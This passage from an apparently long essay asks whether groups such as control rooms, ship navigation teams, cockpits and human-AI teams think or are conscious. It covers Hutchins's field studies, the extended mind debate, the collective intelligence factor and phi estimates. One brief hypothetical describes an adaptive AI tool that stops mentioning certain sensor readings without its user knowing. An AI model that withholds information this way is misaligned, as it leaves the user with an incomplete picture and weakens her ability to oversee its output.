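With suitable software, the control room could have perhaps eleven of the fourteen indicators. Butlin and colleagues found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of 2023. It seems more likely that the list provides much weaker evidence of consciousness when applied to a group than that a well-equipped control room was a better candidate than any of those systems.

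One problem is deciding whose properties to count. Each operator is conscious, and so presumably has whatever the correct theory requires. If a group inherited its members' indicators, any two people in a lift would score highly. A reasonable rule is to count only properties that would disappear if the members were disconnected but otherwise unchanged. The twelve-line bottleneck passes this test, but the quality space inside each operator's visual system does not. The same rule is needed for the AI system, because its own indicators are not evidence about the room unless the room's working depends on how they connect to everyone else.

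A deeper problem is how much an indicator should change anyone's mind. In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a comment on a later statement of the method, Koch (2026) describes multiplying the odds that a system is conscious by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the indicator is in a conscious system than in an unconscious one. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and the ratio is 10, they rise to 1 to 100. But no one can check the ratio for artificial systems, because we don't know on independent grounds that any of them are conscious. Evidence from people and animals can help only if an indicator means the same thing in a very different kind of system, and Koch argues that biological evidence alone cannot establish this.

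Groups present the same difficulty, and there is a particular reason to expect a low ratio for them. Managers install shared displays, label doubtful reports and forecast workloads to keep the water running. Well-run control rooms would have these features whether or not they had experiences, so finding the features should barely change the odds that a control room has experiences. Koch recommends moving step by step from familiar systems to stranger ones, varying what they are made of, how their parts affect one another and how they change over time, but a control room differs from a brain in all three respects at once.

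### Consciousness as communication

In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (December 2025), Stephen Fitz of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness proposes that consciousness arises when many predictive agents communicate. Fitz starts from groups instead of extending a theory of individual brains to them. No agent sees everything, and each can send its neighbours only a compressed version of what it expects. As the agents learn to understand one another, they may form a shared model that includes the group itself. On this proposal, your own consciousness is already collective, because it arises from exchanges between many small predictive units in your cortex.

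Fitz wants to study the process in a simulation whose physical world is the Game of Life. Each patch of the grid has its own small neural network, which observes the cells there and learns to predict what they will do next. The networks first work alone, then exchange messages of limited size. Researchers can then look for signs that the networks jointly represent lasting patterns such as gliders and, eventually, themselves.

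Fitz measures how well one agent understands another by how much of the other's internal state it can reconstruct from the other's message. Suppose an operator distinguishes four equally likely conditions of a pumping station, which takes 2 bits, but her shorthand has only two words. Her colleague can then recover at most 1 bit. Agents gradually adjust how they write and read messages, and he thinks a collective identity forms when these private codes come to match. He also proposes measuring how interdependent the agents are, how many of their predictions are about other predictions, how long their internal patterns last, and how much changes in their representations affect what the system does.

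The control room fits this description unusually well. Its members predict what the network will do, none of them sees all of it, and they use abbreviations that newcomers can't follow. The AI system may learn their shorthand while they learn how to phrase things for it. A summary that included "we are short of people in the north and will probably miss a second failure" would be a shared prediction about the room itself.

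But so does almost any experienced team, from a kitchen to an orchestra, and Fitz gives no independent reason to think that such teams have experiences. In the paper, which he describes as the introduction to a long-term research programme, he assumes from the start that consciousness is an emergent property of collective intelligence. The simulation could test part of the idea. If a shared self-model appeared when the networks exchanged messages and not when they worked alone, that would be good evidence that communication produces self-models. To argue from a shared self-model to experience, Fitz relies on functionalism, just as List's critics do when they move from a group's awareness to its consciousness. He argues that a theory can be valuable for unifying what we know before it yields new predictions, and gives Newton's theory of gravitation as his example. But Newton was explaining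 planetary motions that people could already observe, whereas nobody has yet observed an experience that belongs to a group.

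## Field studies of crews and their instruments

If thinking consists of turning one representation into another, researchers can watch a group do some of it. On a ship's bridge, for example, people pass much of the information aloud or on paper. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) treated the navigation team of a US Navy ship, which he gave the pseudonym *Palau*, as a single computing system. He had gone aboard to study how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings, and realised only after his first spell at sea how important it was that the work was spread across a team. He recorded the sailors' speech and transcribed it.

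### One position fix

Near land, the team works out the ship's position every few minutes. If a lighthouse is due east of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs due west from the lighthouse. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Charles Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describes how the *Palau*'s team did this, and Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, gives a slightly simpler version. The main steps are:

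| Step | Who does it, and with what | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Line up a landmark in a telescopic sight | A bearing taker on one side of the ship, with an alidade | A point on a compass scale |
| Read the scale | The same bearing taker | Three spoken digits |
| Write the digits down and repeat them aloud | The recorder on the bridge, who hears them over a telephone circuit | An entry in the bearing log |
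| Turn the digits back into a direction | The plotter, with a protractor-like tool called a hoey | An angle |
| Draw the line, then do the same for two more landmarks | The plotter, on the chart | Three lines that form a small triangle around the ship's position |

Each person on the team performs a task that is trivial for someone with the training, and doing these tasks in the right order gives the ship's position without anyone doing trigonometry. The chart also contributes by preserving directions, so the lines drawn on it cross at the point that corresponds to the ship's position.

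The tools also save arithmetic when the team needs the ship's speed. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, explains the three-minute rule. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile, so a ship that covers 100 yards in three minutes is travelling at one nautical mile an hour, or one knot. The navigator spans the distance between two successive fixes with a pair of dividers and moves the dividers to a scale marked in yards. If the point falls on 1500, the navigator ignores the last two zeros and reads the speed as 15 knots.

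The third line on the chart is there to reveal mistakes, since a wrong bearing enlarges the triangle that the lines form. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins report that the teams they observed on several ships made surprisingly many errors, but caught and corrected virtually all of them before they left the team. If a landmark is 4,000 yards away, an error of one degree moves its line by about 70 yards near the ship, and a bearing taker who says 182 instead of 128 turns the line by 54 degrees. He may not notice the mistake, because he can do his job as a "meter reader" without thinking of the number as a direction, whereas the plotter has to think of it as a direction to draw the line.

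The plotter is also likely to know how the mistake came about. Sailors start with the simplest jobs, which involve collecting data, and later move on to processing it, so someone who receives a bad bearing has usually taken bearings himself. Seifert and Hutchins do not think anyone planned this progression, but it makes the team better at diagnosing errors. Some ships also appoint an evaluator, who watches the work without doing any of it. Giving the evaluator a share of the computing might reduce errors, but the team would then catch fewer of them.

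A study of one sailor at a time could establish how often a bearing taker misreads a scale, but not how often the ship ends up with a wrong position, which depends on who hears whom and on the third plotted line. The team's work is therefore a good example of group cognition. It also shows how functional awareness can exist without shared awareness. According to Bazerman, no one is ever aware of everything happening in the process, yet the ship's position is on the chart, where the officer directing the ship's movements can use it.

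Whether the team is one system is less clear. In Blomberg's interpretation, Hutchins puts the boundaries of a cognitive system where the density of interaction drops steeply, and allows them to shift as the task changes. A bearing taker interacts densely with the alidade while he lines up a landmark. He then reports the bearing by telephone as three digits, which carry at most about 8.5 bits because there are only 360 possible bearings. By the density standard, the telephone line looks more like a boundary between two systems than a connection inside one. The team could still be a single system by a different standard, that its parts serve a common purpose.

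### How a cockpit remembers

Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, applies the same approach to the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, an airliner. An airliner's wings suit fast flight and cannot hold it up at low speed, so as it slows to land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wings. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew needs the right speeds because they must extend the panels before the aircraft is too slow, but extending them too early strains them.

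About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument. Suppose it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds, leaves it where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to the right places around the edge of an airspeed dial:

- 227 knots, the minimum without slats or flaps
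- 177 knots, the minimum with slats only
- 152 knots, the minimum with slats, and flaps at 15 degrees
- 128 knots, the landing speed with slats, and flaps at 40 degrees.

When the needle approaches the first bug, the pilot flying calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the lever. They need only see that the needle is close to the bug and know what that bug means, without recalling the number 227. A fifth bug, inside the dial, marks the speed to hold on the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Pilots found this use for the base, and the designers had not foreseen it. The specifications for a similar dial on Boeing aircraft do not state the width of the base, according to an engineer who wrote them.

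The bugs replace the task of remembering and comparing numbers with one of judging distances on a dial. Hutchins denies that they are memory aids, because they do not improve either pilot's memory. He argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, meaning that it creates a representation, saves it, and later uses it to organise what happens. One could test this claim by secretly moving the bugs on both dials. The crew would then tend to extend the slats at the wrong speed, although neither pilot's memory had changed. They might also catch the error by looking at the card, which is another part of the same system.

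But this definition of memory is very broad. A cook who sets a timer and later responds to it forms, with the timer, a system that remembers in the same sense. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) accepts similar cases, describing a queue at a counter as a public way of remembering who arrived first. He adds that his approach, distributed cognition, is a perspective that "makes no empirical claims" of its own, although researchers can test hypotheses within it. If one can look at anything from this perspective, being able to look at a cockpit this way is no evidence that a cockpit is like a mind.

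The cockpit paper also differs from the ship study in its evidence. Hutchins had observed crews on more than a hundred flights, but he presents a stylised account based on an airline's manual, so it mainly describes how the cockpit's memory works when everyone follows the procedure. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that accounts of this kind fall short of describing the system formed by the pilots and their equipment.

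### Who is aware of the air battle?

Specialists in ergonomics use the term *situation awareness* for knowing what is going on around you during a task. Mica Endsley's standard model divides it into noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Her model is about what a person knows, while Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of the whole system in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. They argue that each agent in a system has its own awareness, which may be very different from the others' as long as it is compatible with theirs. They do not think people with different jobs should always try to share their awareness. The *Palau*'s bearing taker and plotter are a good example, because the plotter would gain little from seeing the lighthouse.

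Stewart and Stanton, in *Distributed situation awareness in an airborne warning and control system*, applied this theory to the crew of an E-3D, a military aircraft that uses radar to follow and direct an air battle. During simulated battles, they collected data on how the work was organised, what the crew said to one another and what people did at critical decision points. They used the data to build *propositional networks*, diagrams that link the things one has to know about. A diagram of the control room, for example, would link "pumping station", "power cut" and "generator". They then identified the most important items in each phase of the battle and found that what the system was aware of, and which agents had that awareness, changed between phases.

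This is useful to anyone deciding what a crew should see on its screens and when. But the networks record what information was in use and where, and one could describe the same changes by listing what each crew member knew in each phase. The study therefore does not settle whether awareness belongs to the system or to the people in it.

Endsley objects that only people are aware. A display can show the position of an enemy aircraft, but only a person can notice the aircraft and understand what it is about to do. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley reviews criticisms of her model, including the claim that it locates awareness only in the head, and argues that they rest on misunderstandings.

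Defenders of the distributed theory reply that the system is often the right place to look when something goes wrong. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) answers the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who had questioned the idea of situation awareness because it treats an operator who "lost" it as a broken component. The paper agrees that this would be a bad way to explain accidents, and argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. If a crew misjudges its height because two correct displays use different units, it makes little sense to look for the fault in one person's attention. Another review, *State-of-Science*, recommends choosing a model of individuals, teams or systems according to the problem.

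That advice works for engineers, because a model can be useful even if nothing in the world is aware in the way it describes. On the question of collective awareness, Endsley is right that storing information is not enough, as with the unread report in the control room. But her objection does not rule out functional awareness in a system where one member reports a fact, another reasons from it and another acts on it. If she means that the system does not experience anything, she may well be right, but that is no objection to a theory about how crews use information.

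### When a tool is part of a mind

Hutchins asks what a team computes, while Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), ask where one person's mind stops. They suggest that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head.

In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the note plays the same part in his life as her memory does in hers. To avoid counting every library as part of its readers' minds, they mention four features of Otto's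 case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. The information in it is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth condition, since a person might acquire a belief without consciously accepting it. The conditions concern beliefs, not experiences, and Clark denies that experience extends in the same way.

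The speed bugs do surprisingly badly on this test. They are easy to see, and the pilots set them deliberately, but an airline does not want its crews to accept them automatically. Before landing, each pilot has to check their own bugs against the other pilot's and against the card. This checking makes the cockpit's memory reliable, but it also makes the bugs less like part of either pilot's mind. Evidence that a group remembers well therefore does not show that its members' minds have extended into their instruments. Otto's notebook also does not show that he and the notebook form a group with a mind of its own.

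Blomberg similarly distinguishes Hutchins's claim that the navigation team computes from his claims that thinking can extend beyond the skull and that the team as a whole can perceive, remember and reason. One can accept the first and reject the other two. Blomberg also notes that Clark and Chalmers's view still centres on one organism, whereas often no single person controls the systems that Hutchins studies.

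### Being connected and being a part

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of extended minds of confusing a cause with a part, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. A kidney filters blood only because the heart pumps blood through it, but the filtering takes place in the kidney, not the heart. Likewise, Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but it does not follow that any of his thinking takes place in the notebook.

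They also say that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone's conventions, and must work in roughly the way that human thinking does. They argue that, as things stand, only processes in brains meet this standard. According to Blomberg, they regard Hutchins's theory as an account of "naturally occurring computation", not of cognition. They can therefore accept every row of the table above.

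Clark replies that nobody claims the notebook starts to think because it is close to a thinker. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it is part of a person's thinking because of what it contributes to a larger system, and he holds that the same is true of the notebook. This answers the charge of a simple fallacy, since his argument rests on the notebook's role and not merely on its connection to Otto. The remaining disagreement is about whether that role is similar enough to that of a memory. The two are alike if we describe the role broadly, as storing an address and guiding Otto to it. A more detailed description shows a difference, because people remember words better if they produced the words themselves, but can look up every word on a written list equally well.

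Clark answers the point about meaning by noting that conventional symbols can play a part in thinking that happens entirely in the head, as when someone solves a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles. This seems to show that not every part of a thought needs a meaning of its own. It does not show that a system could think if none of its parts had one, but a navigation team includes several people, so no one has to claim this about it.

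Hutchins's later work gives Adams and Aizawa some support. In his 2010 paper, Hutchins returns to the three-minute rule and argues that people turn marks into representations by treating them in certain ways. The same gap between the points of the dividers is a distance when the navigator measures it on the chart and a speed when he reads it off the scale a moment later. If Hutchins is right, the computation does pass through the dividers, but they represent a speed only because of what the navigator does with them. This counts against the claim that the tools think, but less against the claim that the navigator and his tools think together.

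### Rupert's case against group minds

The philosopher Robert Rupert raises a different objection, about explanation. He agrees that we must study how people use their surroundings to understand how they think, but he denies that we need to treat those surroundings as part of anyone's mind, or to suppose that a group has a mind. On the *Palau*, the bearing taker sees the lighthouse, the recorder believes what he hears and the plotter intends to draw a line. Together with the digits, the log and the chart, these form a complete chain of causes leading to a position, so we don't need a further belief, held by the team, to explain it. According to Blomberg, Rupert thinks such systems may compute "of a sort", but that calling them cognitive explains nothing more.

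One reply is that this argument would also rule out individual minds. Neurons form a complete chain of causes from Inga's ears to her feet, yet we still explain her walk by saying that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Rupert can answer that neurons have no beliefs, so talking about Inga's beliefs adds a kind of explanation that was missing, whereas an account of the sailors already includes their beliefs.

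A better reply is that a list of what each sailor believes doesn't fully explain why the ship's position is so much more reliable than the bearings. The explanation must also include facts about how the team works as a whole, such as the third line, the telephone circuit on which others can hear a mistake, and the order in which sailors move from job to job. Hutchins also tested the importance of organisation by varying how simulated communities of simple neural networks communicated, and found that more communication was not always better.

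Rupert could accept all of this. It shows that explanations need to mention the team's organisation, but a factory's organisation also affects the quality of its shoes, and we don't conclude that the factory thinks. It would help to have evidence that the organisation works like reasoning or memory in particular. The navigation team provides some, because it uses some representations to correct others, which making shoes does not require. Whether that is enough depends on how much we require of something before we call it a mind. Blomberg concludes that Hutchins's approach, as a theory of human cognition, rests on the contentious claim that the team has some form of agency. List's account of group agents is more useful here than observations from a single voyage, because it specifies what a team would need in order to have goals and beliefs of its own.

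### Language models and adaptive tools

Unlike Otto's notebook, which contains only what he writes in it, a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before, and it may change how it answers as it learns about its user. Suppose an engineer in the control room has worked with the same AI system for a year. She asks it which pumps tend to seize in cold weather and acts on the answer.

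The system probably meets the first two conditions, since she uses it all day and it answers in seconds, though its supplier could replace the model overnight without asking her. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what it does. If it finds a note she wrote in March, she once accepted the information, and the case is much like Otto's. If it works out a new diagnosis, she has never accepted it, and consulting the system is more like asking a colleague. One could drop the fourth condition, as Clark and Chalmers consider doing, but then she might already believe whatever the system *would* tell her on thousands of subjects she has never thought about, which is hard to accept.

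The third condition, automatic acceptance, is the most troubling. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that we should think of AI as part of the self, but also warn against "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement to a machine without reflection. They cite studies in which people who relied too heavily on automated recommendations got worse at spotting mistakes. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, however, a person who accepts every answer without thinking has a better claim to an extended mind than one who checks. If the AI system had to justify its answers, indicate how uncertain they were and draw on several sources, as Gutoreva and colleagues suggest, the engineer would probably accept them less automatically, which would make the system a safer tool but less like a memory.

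This is not a contradiction, since people also trust their own memories too much. The conditions describe when a tool works like a belief, not when it is wise to let it do so. Gutoreva and colleagues also describe a different relationship, which they call symbiotic cognition. People set goals and make judgements, the AI system finds patterns and combines information, and each limits what the other can do. This is closer to the division of labour on the *Palau* than to Otto's use of his notebook.

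Adaptation makes the difference larger. According to Gutoreva and colleagues, AI systems that serve one person over time build a model of that person's preferences and ways of reasoning, and the person and the system change together. For example, the system might learn that the engineer tends to ignore readings from an old sensor, and stop mentioning them. She and the system would then be more closely coupled than Otto and his notebook, since each alters the other. But she would not have decided to leave out those readings and might not know they were missing, whereas Otto can see when a page is gone.

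A tool that adapts in this way begins to meet List's definition of an agent if it keeps its own model of the engineer and chooses what to tell her in pursuit of a goal. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, use the word "humanbot" for a person and an AI system that learn from each other and become tightly coupled while remaining distinct agencies. They admit that the boundaries of such hybrids are often unclear. Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's mind might extend into another person, so the AI system could be a separate agent and still be part of the engineer's mind. But the more it has goals of its own, the more natural it is to describe the two as a team.

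Measuring how closely the engineer and the AI system are coupled would not settle which description is right. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the *mutual information* between a person's decisions and the AI system's, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. Suppose the system recommends "repair" or "wait" equally often. The mutual information is 1 bit if the engineer always follows the recommendation, if she always does the opposite, or if neither influences the other and the same pressure gauge determines both the recommendation and her decision. Gutoreva and colleagues also propose measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI system's suggestions in matched conditions. This would show whether the engineer follows the recommendations or does the opposite, but ruling out the gauge as a common cause would require changing the suggestions and seeing whether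 her decisions changed.

### What the recordings leave out

An observer with a tape recorder can establish that a bearing went from the alidade to the log to the chart, that the plotter caught a mistake, and that nobody did the whole calculation. These observations are good evidence about where a computation takes place, and they do not depend on any theory of consciousness. Hutchins also does not commit to a particular view of what kind of computing goes on inside the sailors' heads.

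For the same reason, such recordings cannot show whether the team has experiences. Suppose the navy replaced the two bearing takers with cameras that read the compass scale and sent the same digits to the bridge. The log, the chart and the position could be exactly as before, although two people would no longer see the lighthouse. If the record of a computation can stay the same when we remove experiences we know were there, we cannot use it to determine whether the team also had an experience of its own.

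A researcher can at least ask a bearing taker what he experiences. If the researcher asks the team what it was like to enter the harbour, one of the sailors will answer and describe his own experience.

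## Measurements of performance and integration in groups of people and computers

Hutchins studied one crew at a time, which is a good way to see how a group works but makes it hard to tell whether some groups think better than others. To find out, psychologists have given hundreds of small groups something like an intelligence test. In one study, they also compared the results with an estimate of phi.

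### A general factor for groups

Charles Spearman documented in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called general intelligence, which typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores on a varied set of tests. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. Most researchers had thought that a group's ability was specific to the task, so that a team that wrote good reports might plan badly.

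In the first study, 40 randomly assigned groups of three brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Finally, each group played draughts against a computer.

Groups that did well on one of the first five tasks tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The largest factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18 per cent. If the five scores were uncorrelated, each factor would still account for about 20 per cent, give or take chance variation. If every pair of tasks had a correlation of exactly 0.28, the largest factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or 42 per cent. The 43 per cent figure therefore adds little information beyond the average correlation.

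The factor, which Woolley and colleagues call *c*, was still useful for prediction. A group's *c* score had a correlation of 0.52 with its success at draughts, while its members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18, which could easily be chance. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. Among 63 people who did this task alone, the more intelligent ones did better. For groups, *c* predicted success but members' average intelligence did not.

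Across both studies, *c* was weakly related to the members' average intelligence (0.15). It was higher in groups whose members were good at judging emotions from pictures of people's eyes (0.26) and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

Woolley and colleagues describe collective intelligence as a property of the group itself, which is true in the sense that one has to test the group to measure it. But a factor summarises differences between groups and does not identify any process within one. If someone timed a hundred laptops on spreadsheets, video editing and games, those that were fast at one task would tend to be fast at the others, and a general factor would summarise that too.

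### Doubts about the factor

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed attempts to replicate the factor. Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded every time, while all the independent attempts had failed at least in part. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. When Rowe and colleagues pooled eight samples, with 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, half the figure for draughts. In the five samples that also measured members' average intelligence, average intelligence correlated with performance at only 0.06. But three earlier meta-analyses of group performance, covering far more research, had found a correlation of about 0.28 between the two.

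*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) summarises several criticisms of *c*. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' intelligence explained much of *c*, and that turn-taking and social sensitivity did not matter. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the factor explained little.

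Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, reanalysed data from 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together best predicted a group's score, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. The reanalysis addresses the complaint about small samples but not the one about independence, because Woolley and her original co-author Thomas Malone were on the team. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, report that a more detailed model, with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning, better fits data from 22 studies with the same numbers of people and groups. The model fits best for established groups, whose members have had time to learn how to work together.

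Blanchard and colleagues gave pairs of people problems with a single correct answer. Members' intelligence and confidence were the strongest predictors of a pair's score. Social sensitivity helped a little, and equal turn-taking did not help. Part of this result is unsurprising, because one of the pairs' tests was a parallel version of the test used to measure individual intelligence. The kind of task would plausibly matter too, since it may be best to let the stronger partner lead on a puzzle with one answer, whereas a brainstorming session suffers if several people say nothing.

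Groups probably differ in general ability, but how far these differences go beyond the ability of their members seems to depend on the task.

### Phi from a record of who was active

In *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, Engel and Malone (2018) applied a measure devised for consciousness to groups of people and computers. They started with 68 groups of four, recruited in the Boston area in 2012, whose collective intelligence an earlier study had examined. Each member worked on shared online tasks at a laptop. Some groups sat together and talked, while others could communicate only by text chat.

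Estimating phi requires a record of the group's successive states. Engel and Malone built this record only from who was active and when, not from what people said or wrote. In the groups that talked, each person had a microphone, and software marked each person as speaking or silent in every fifth of a second. In the chat groups, each line of text counted as one step, with its writer active and the other three members inactive.

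As with the two switches, the estimate is how much you can predict about the whole group's state a little later from its current state, minus how much you can predict about each part from that part alone. The group is split where the connection between its parts is weakest. For conversation, Engel and Malone used a delay of about two seconds, which gave the highest average phi and is roughly how long people take to hear and answer one another.

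Groups with higher phi tended to have higher collective intelligence, with a correlation of 0.37. Differences in phi accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in collective intelligence. One group had very low scores on both measures, and without it the correlation fell to 0.29. The supplementary regression covers 61 groups, so some of the original 68 seem to have dropped out.

As Engel and Malone acknowledge, one cannot calculate the theory's phi from such a record, which covers only the states that happened to occur. They used substitutes that the neuroscientists Adam Barrett and Anil Seth had proposed for such data. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that someone notes every second whether two operators, Ann and Ben, are speaking:

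| What happens | Whole | Ann alone | Ben alone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann speaks at random half the time; Ben answers a second later | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| An alarm sounds at random half the time; Ann reacts at once and Ben a second later | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Ann and Ben strictly take turns | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |

In the second row, neither operator affects the other, yet the estimate is the same as when Ben is answering Ann. The theory's phi would be zero in both cases, because influence runs only one way when Ben is answering Ann and not at all in the second row. Two switches that copy each other would produce the strict turn-taking in the last row if one started on and the other off. That machine had 2 bits of integration when we considered every possible starting state. The score calculated from the record alone is negative, because each operator's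 own past is enough to predict what that operator does next.

The estimate of phi may also partly measure how evenly people participate. If four people write equally often in a chat, identifying who wrote a given line takes 2 bits, and the estimate cannot exceed that. If one person writes 85 per cent of the lines and the others 5 per cent each, the limit falls to about 0.85 bits. Woolley and colleagues had already found that groups do better when nobody dominates, so phi might predict collective intelligence for the same reason that a simple count of turns would. Engel and Malone list relative participation among the alternatives that future research should compare with phi.

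### Wikipedia and the Internet

For their second study, Engel and Malone took 999 articles from Wikipedia's list of vital articles and examined the edits in the 30, 60 and 90 days before each change in an article's quality rating. They treated each edit as a time step at which only the editor who made it was active. Phi was highest for the editors of articles that reached the top two ratings, lower for the next two ratings, and lowest for the bottom rating. The relationship held after Engel and Malone controlled for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor. Editors who are preparing an article for promotion probably coordinate more in those weeks than they otherwise would, so the result doesn't show that integration improves articles.

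They also had to change the method, because there are 8,191 ways to divide 14 editors into two parts and more than 10²⁹ ways to divide 100. Instead of searching for the weakest division, they treated each editor as a separate part. For articles with 14 editors or fewer, where they could do both calculations, the two results had a correlation of 0.83. But finding the weakest division is essential to the theory. If one set of editors worked only on an article's history section and another only on its geography section, and neither responded to the other, the theory's phi for all of them together would be zero. The shortcut could still give a high value because the editors within each set respond to one another.

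The third study used the same shortcut on Internet traffic from 2008 to 2014. A monitor in San Jose had recorded which computers sent data through a major link. Engel and Malone counted a computer as active if it sent anything in a given tenth of a second. They found that phi rose over the six years, though the number of computers in each sample stayed the same.

This is the least secure of the three results. The researchers examined one minute of traffic from each of a series of dates about six months apart. Between 200,000 and 1.6 million computers sent data in each minute, but the calculations became unstable at around 200 computers, so the researchers averaged the estimates from 100 samples of 100 computers for each date. The trend appeared with three sampling methods that partly followed the connections between computers, but not with completely random sampling. The researchers had expected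 this difference, because computers picked at random from such a large number rarely interact much.

In 67 per cent of cases, the program at first gave no value or an impossible one, such as a negative number. Engel and Malone then removed the 5 per cent of computers whose activity varied least and tried again, on average about twice, until they got a possible value. They argue that such computers would have added little to phi. The same problem had affected 19.5 per cent of the Wikipedia cases.

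The recording site also changed its hardware between September 2011 and March 2012, and the measured phi dropped. Engel and Malone added a term for the hardware change to their statistical model and adjusted the later values upwards. The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that the new hardware caused the whole drop, which is hard to check with so few dates on either side of the change.

Engel and Malone propose phi as a possible measure of how well a group collaborates, one that researchers could obtain by watching people work instead of testing them. They don't claim that the groups or the Internet were conscious. They mention the exclusion postulate and the dispute over whether phi measures consciousness at all, and say only that well-performing groups appear to have the kinds of complexity that some neuroscientists consider "necessary (but not sufficient)" for consciousness.

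### People working with AI systems

The computers in the Boston study only carried messages, whereas the AI system in the control room sorts reports and draws conclusions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together did the same task. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

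The benefit of combining people with an AI system depended largely on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination tended to beat both. In one experiment, the AI system identified birds in photographs correctly 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the AI system's advice 90 per cent. In the same experiment, people were much worse than the AI system at spotting fake hotel reviews (55 per cent against 73), and with its advice they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

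Most of those AI systems were simple by today's standards. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI system alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI systems handled different parts of the task, though the experiments may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some extracted figures may be wrong.

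Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a combination needs in order to beat both of its members. Suppose an operator and an AI system each judge whether 100 alarms are genuine:

| | Number of alarms | Final decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI system is right | 22 | 18 |
| Only the operator is right | 12 | 9 |
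| Both are wrong | 8 | 0 |

The AI system alone would be right 80 times and the operator 70 times, but together they are right 85 times. They beat the AI system because the operator corrects nine of its mistakes and spoils only four of its correct answers. They beat the operator because the AI system corrects 18 of her mistakes and misleads her only three times. If both made the same mistakes, neither could correct the other. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI system because it is so much better than they are. If AI systems continue to improve faster than people, this trap should become more common.

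People may also need a chance to learn when the AI system is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten described experiments in which participants learned the correct answers. In those experiments, combinations of people and AI tended to do slightly better than the better member alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Combinations did clearly worse when participants received explanations from the AI system but never learned whether it had been right. No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. If feedback matters, the average result probably understates how well an experienced control room team can perform, since its crews drive to the pumping station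 and see what happened.

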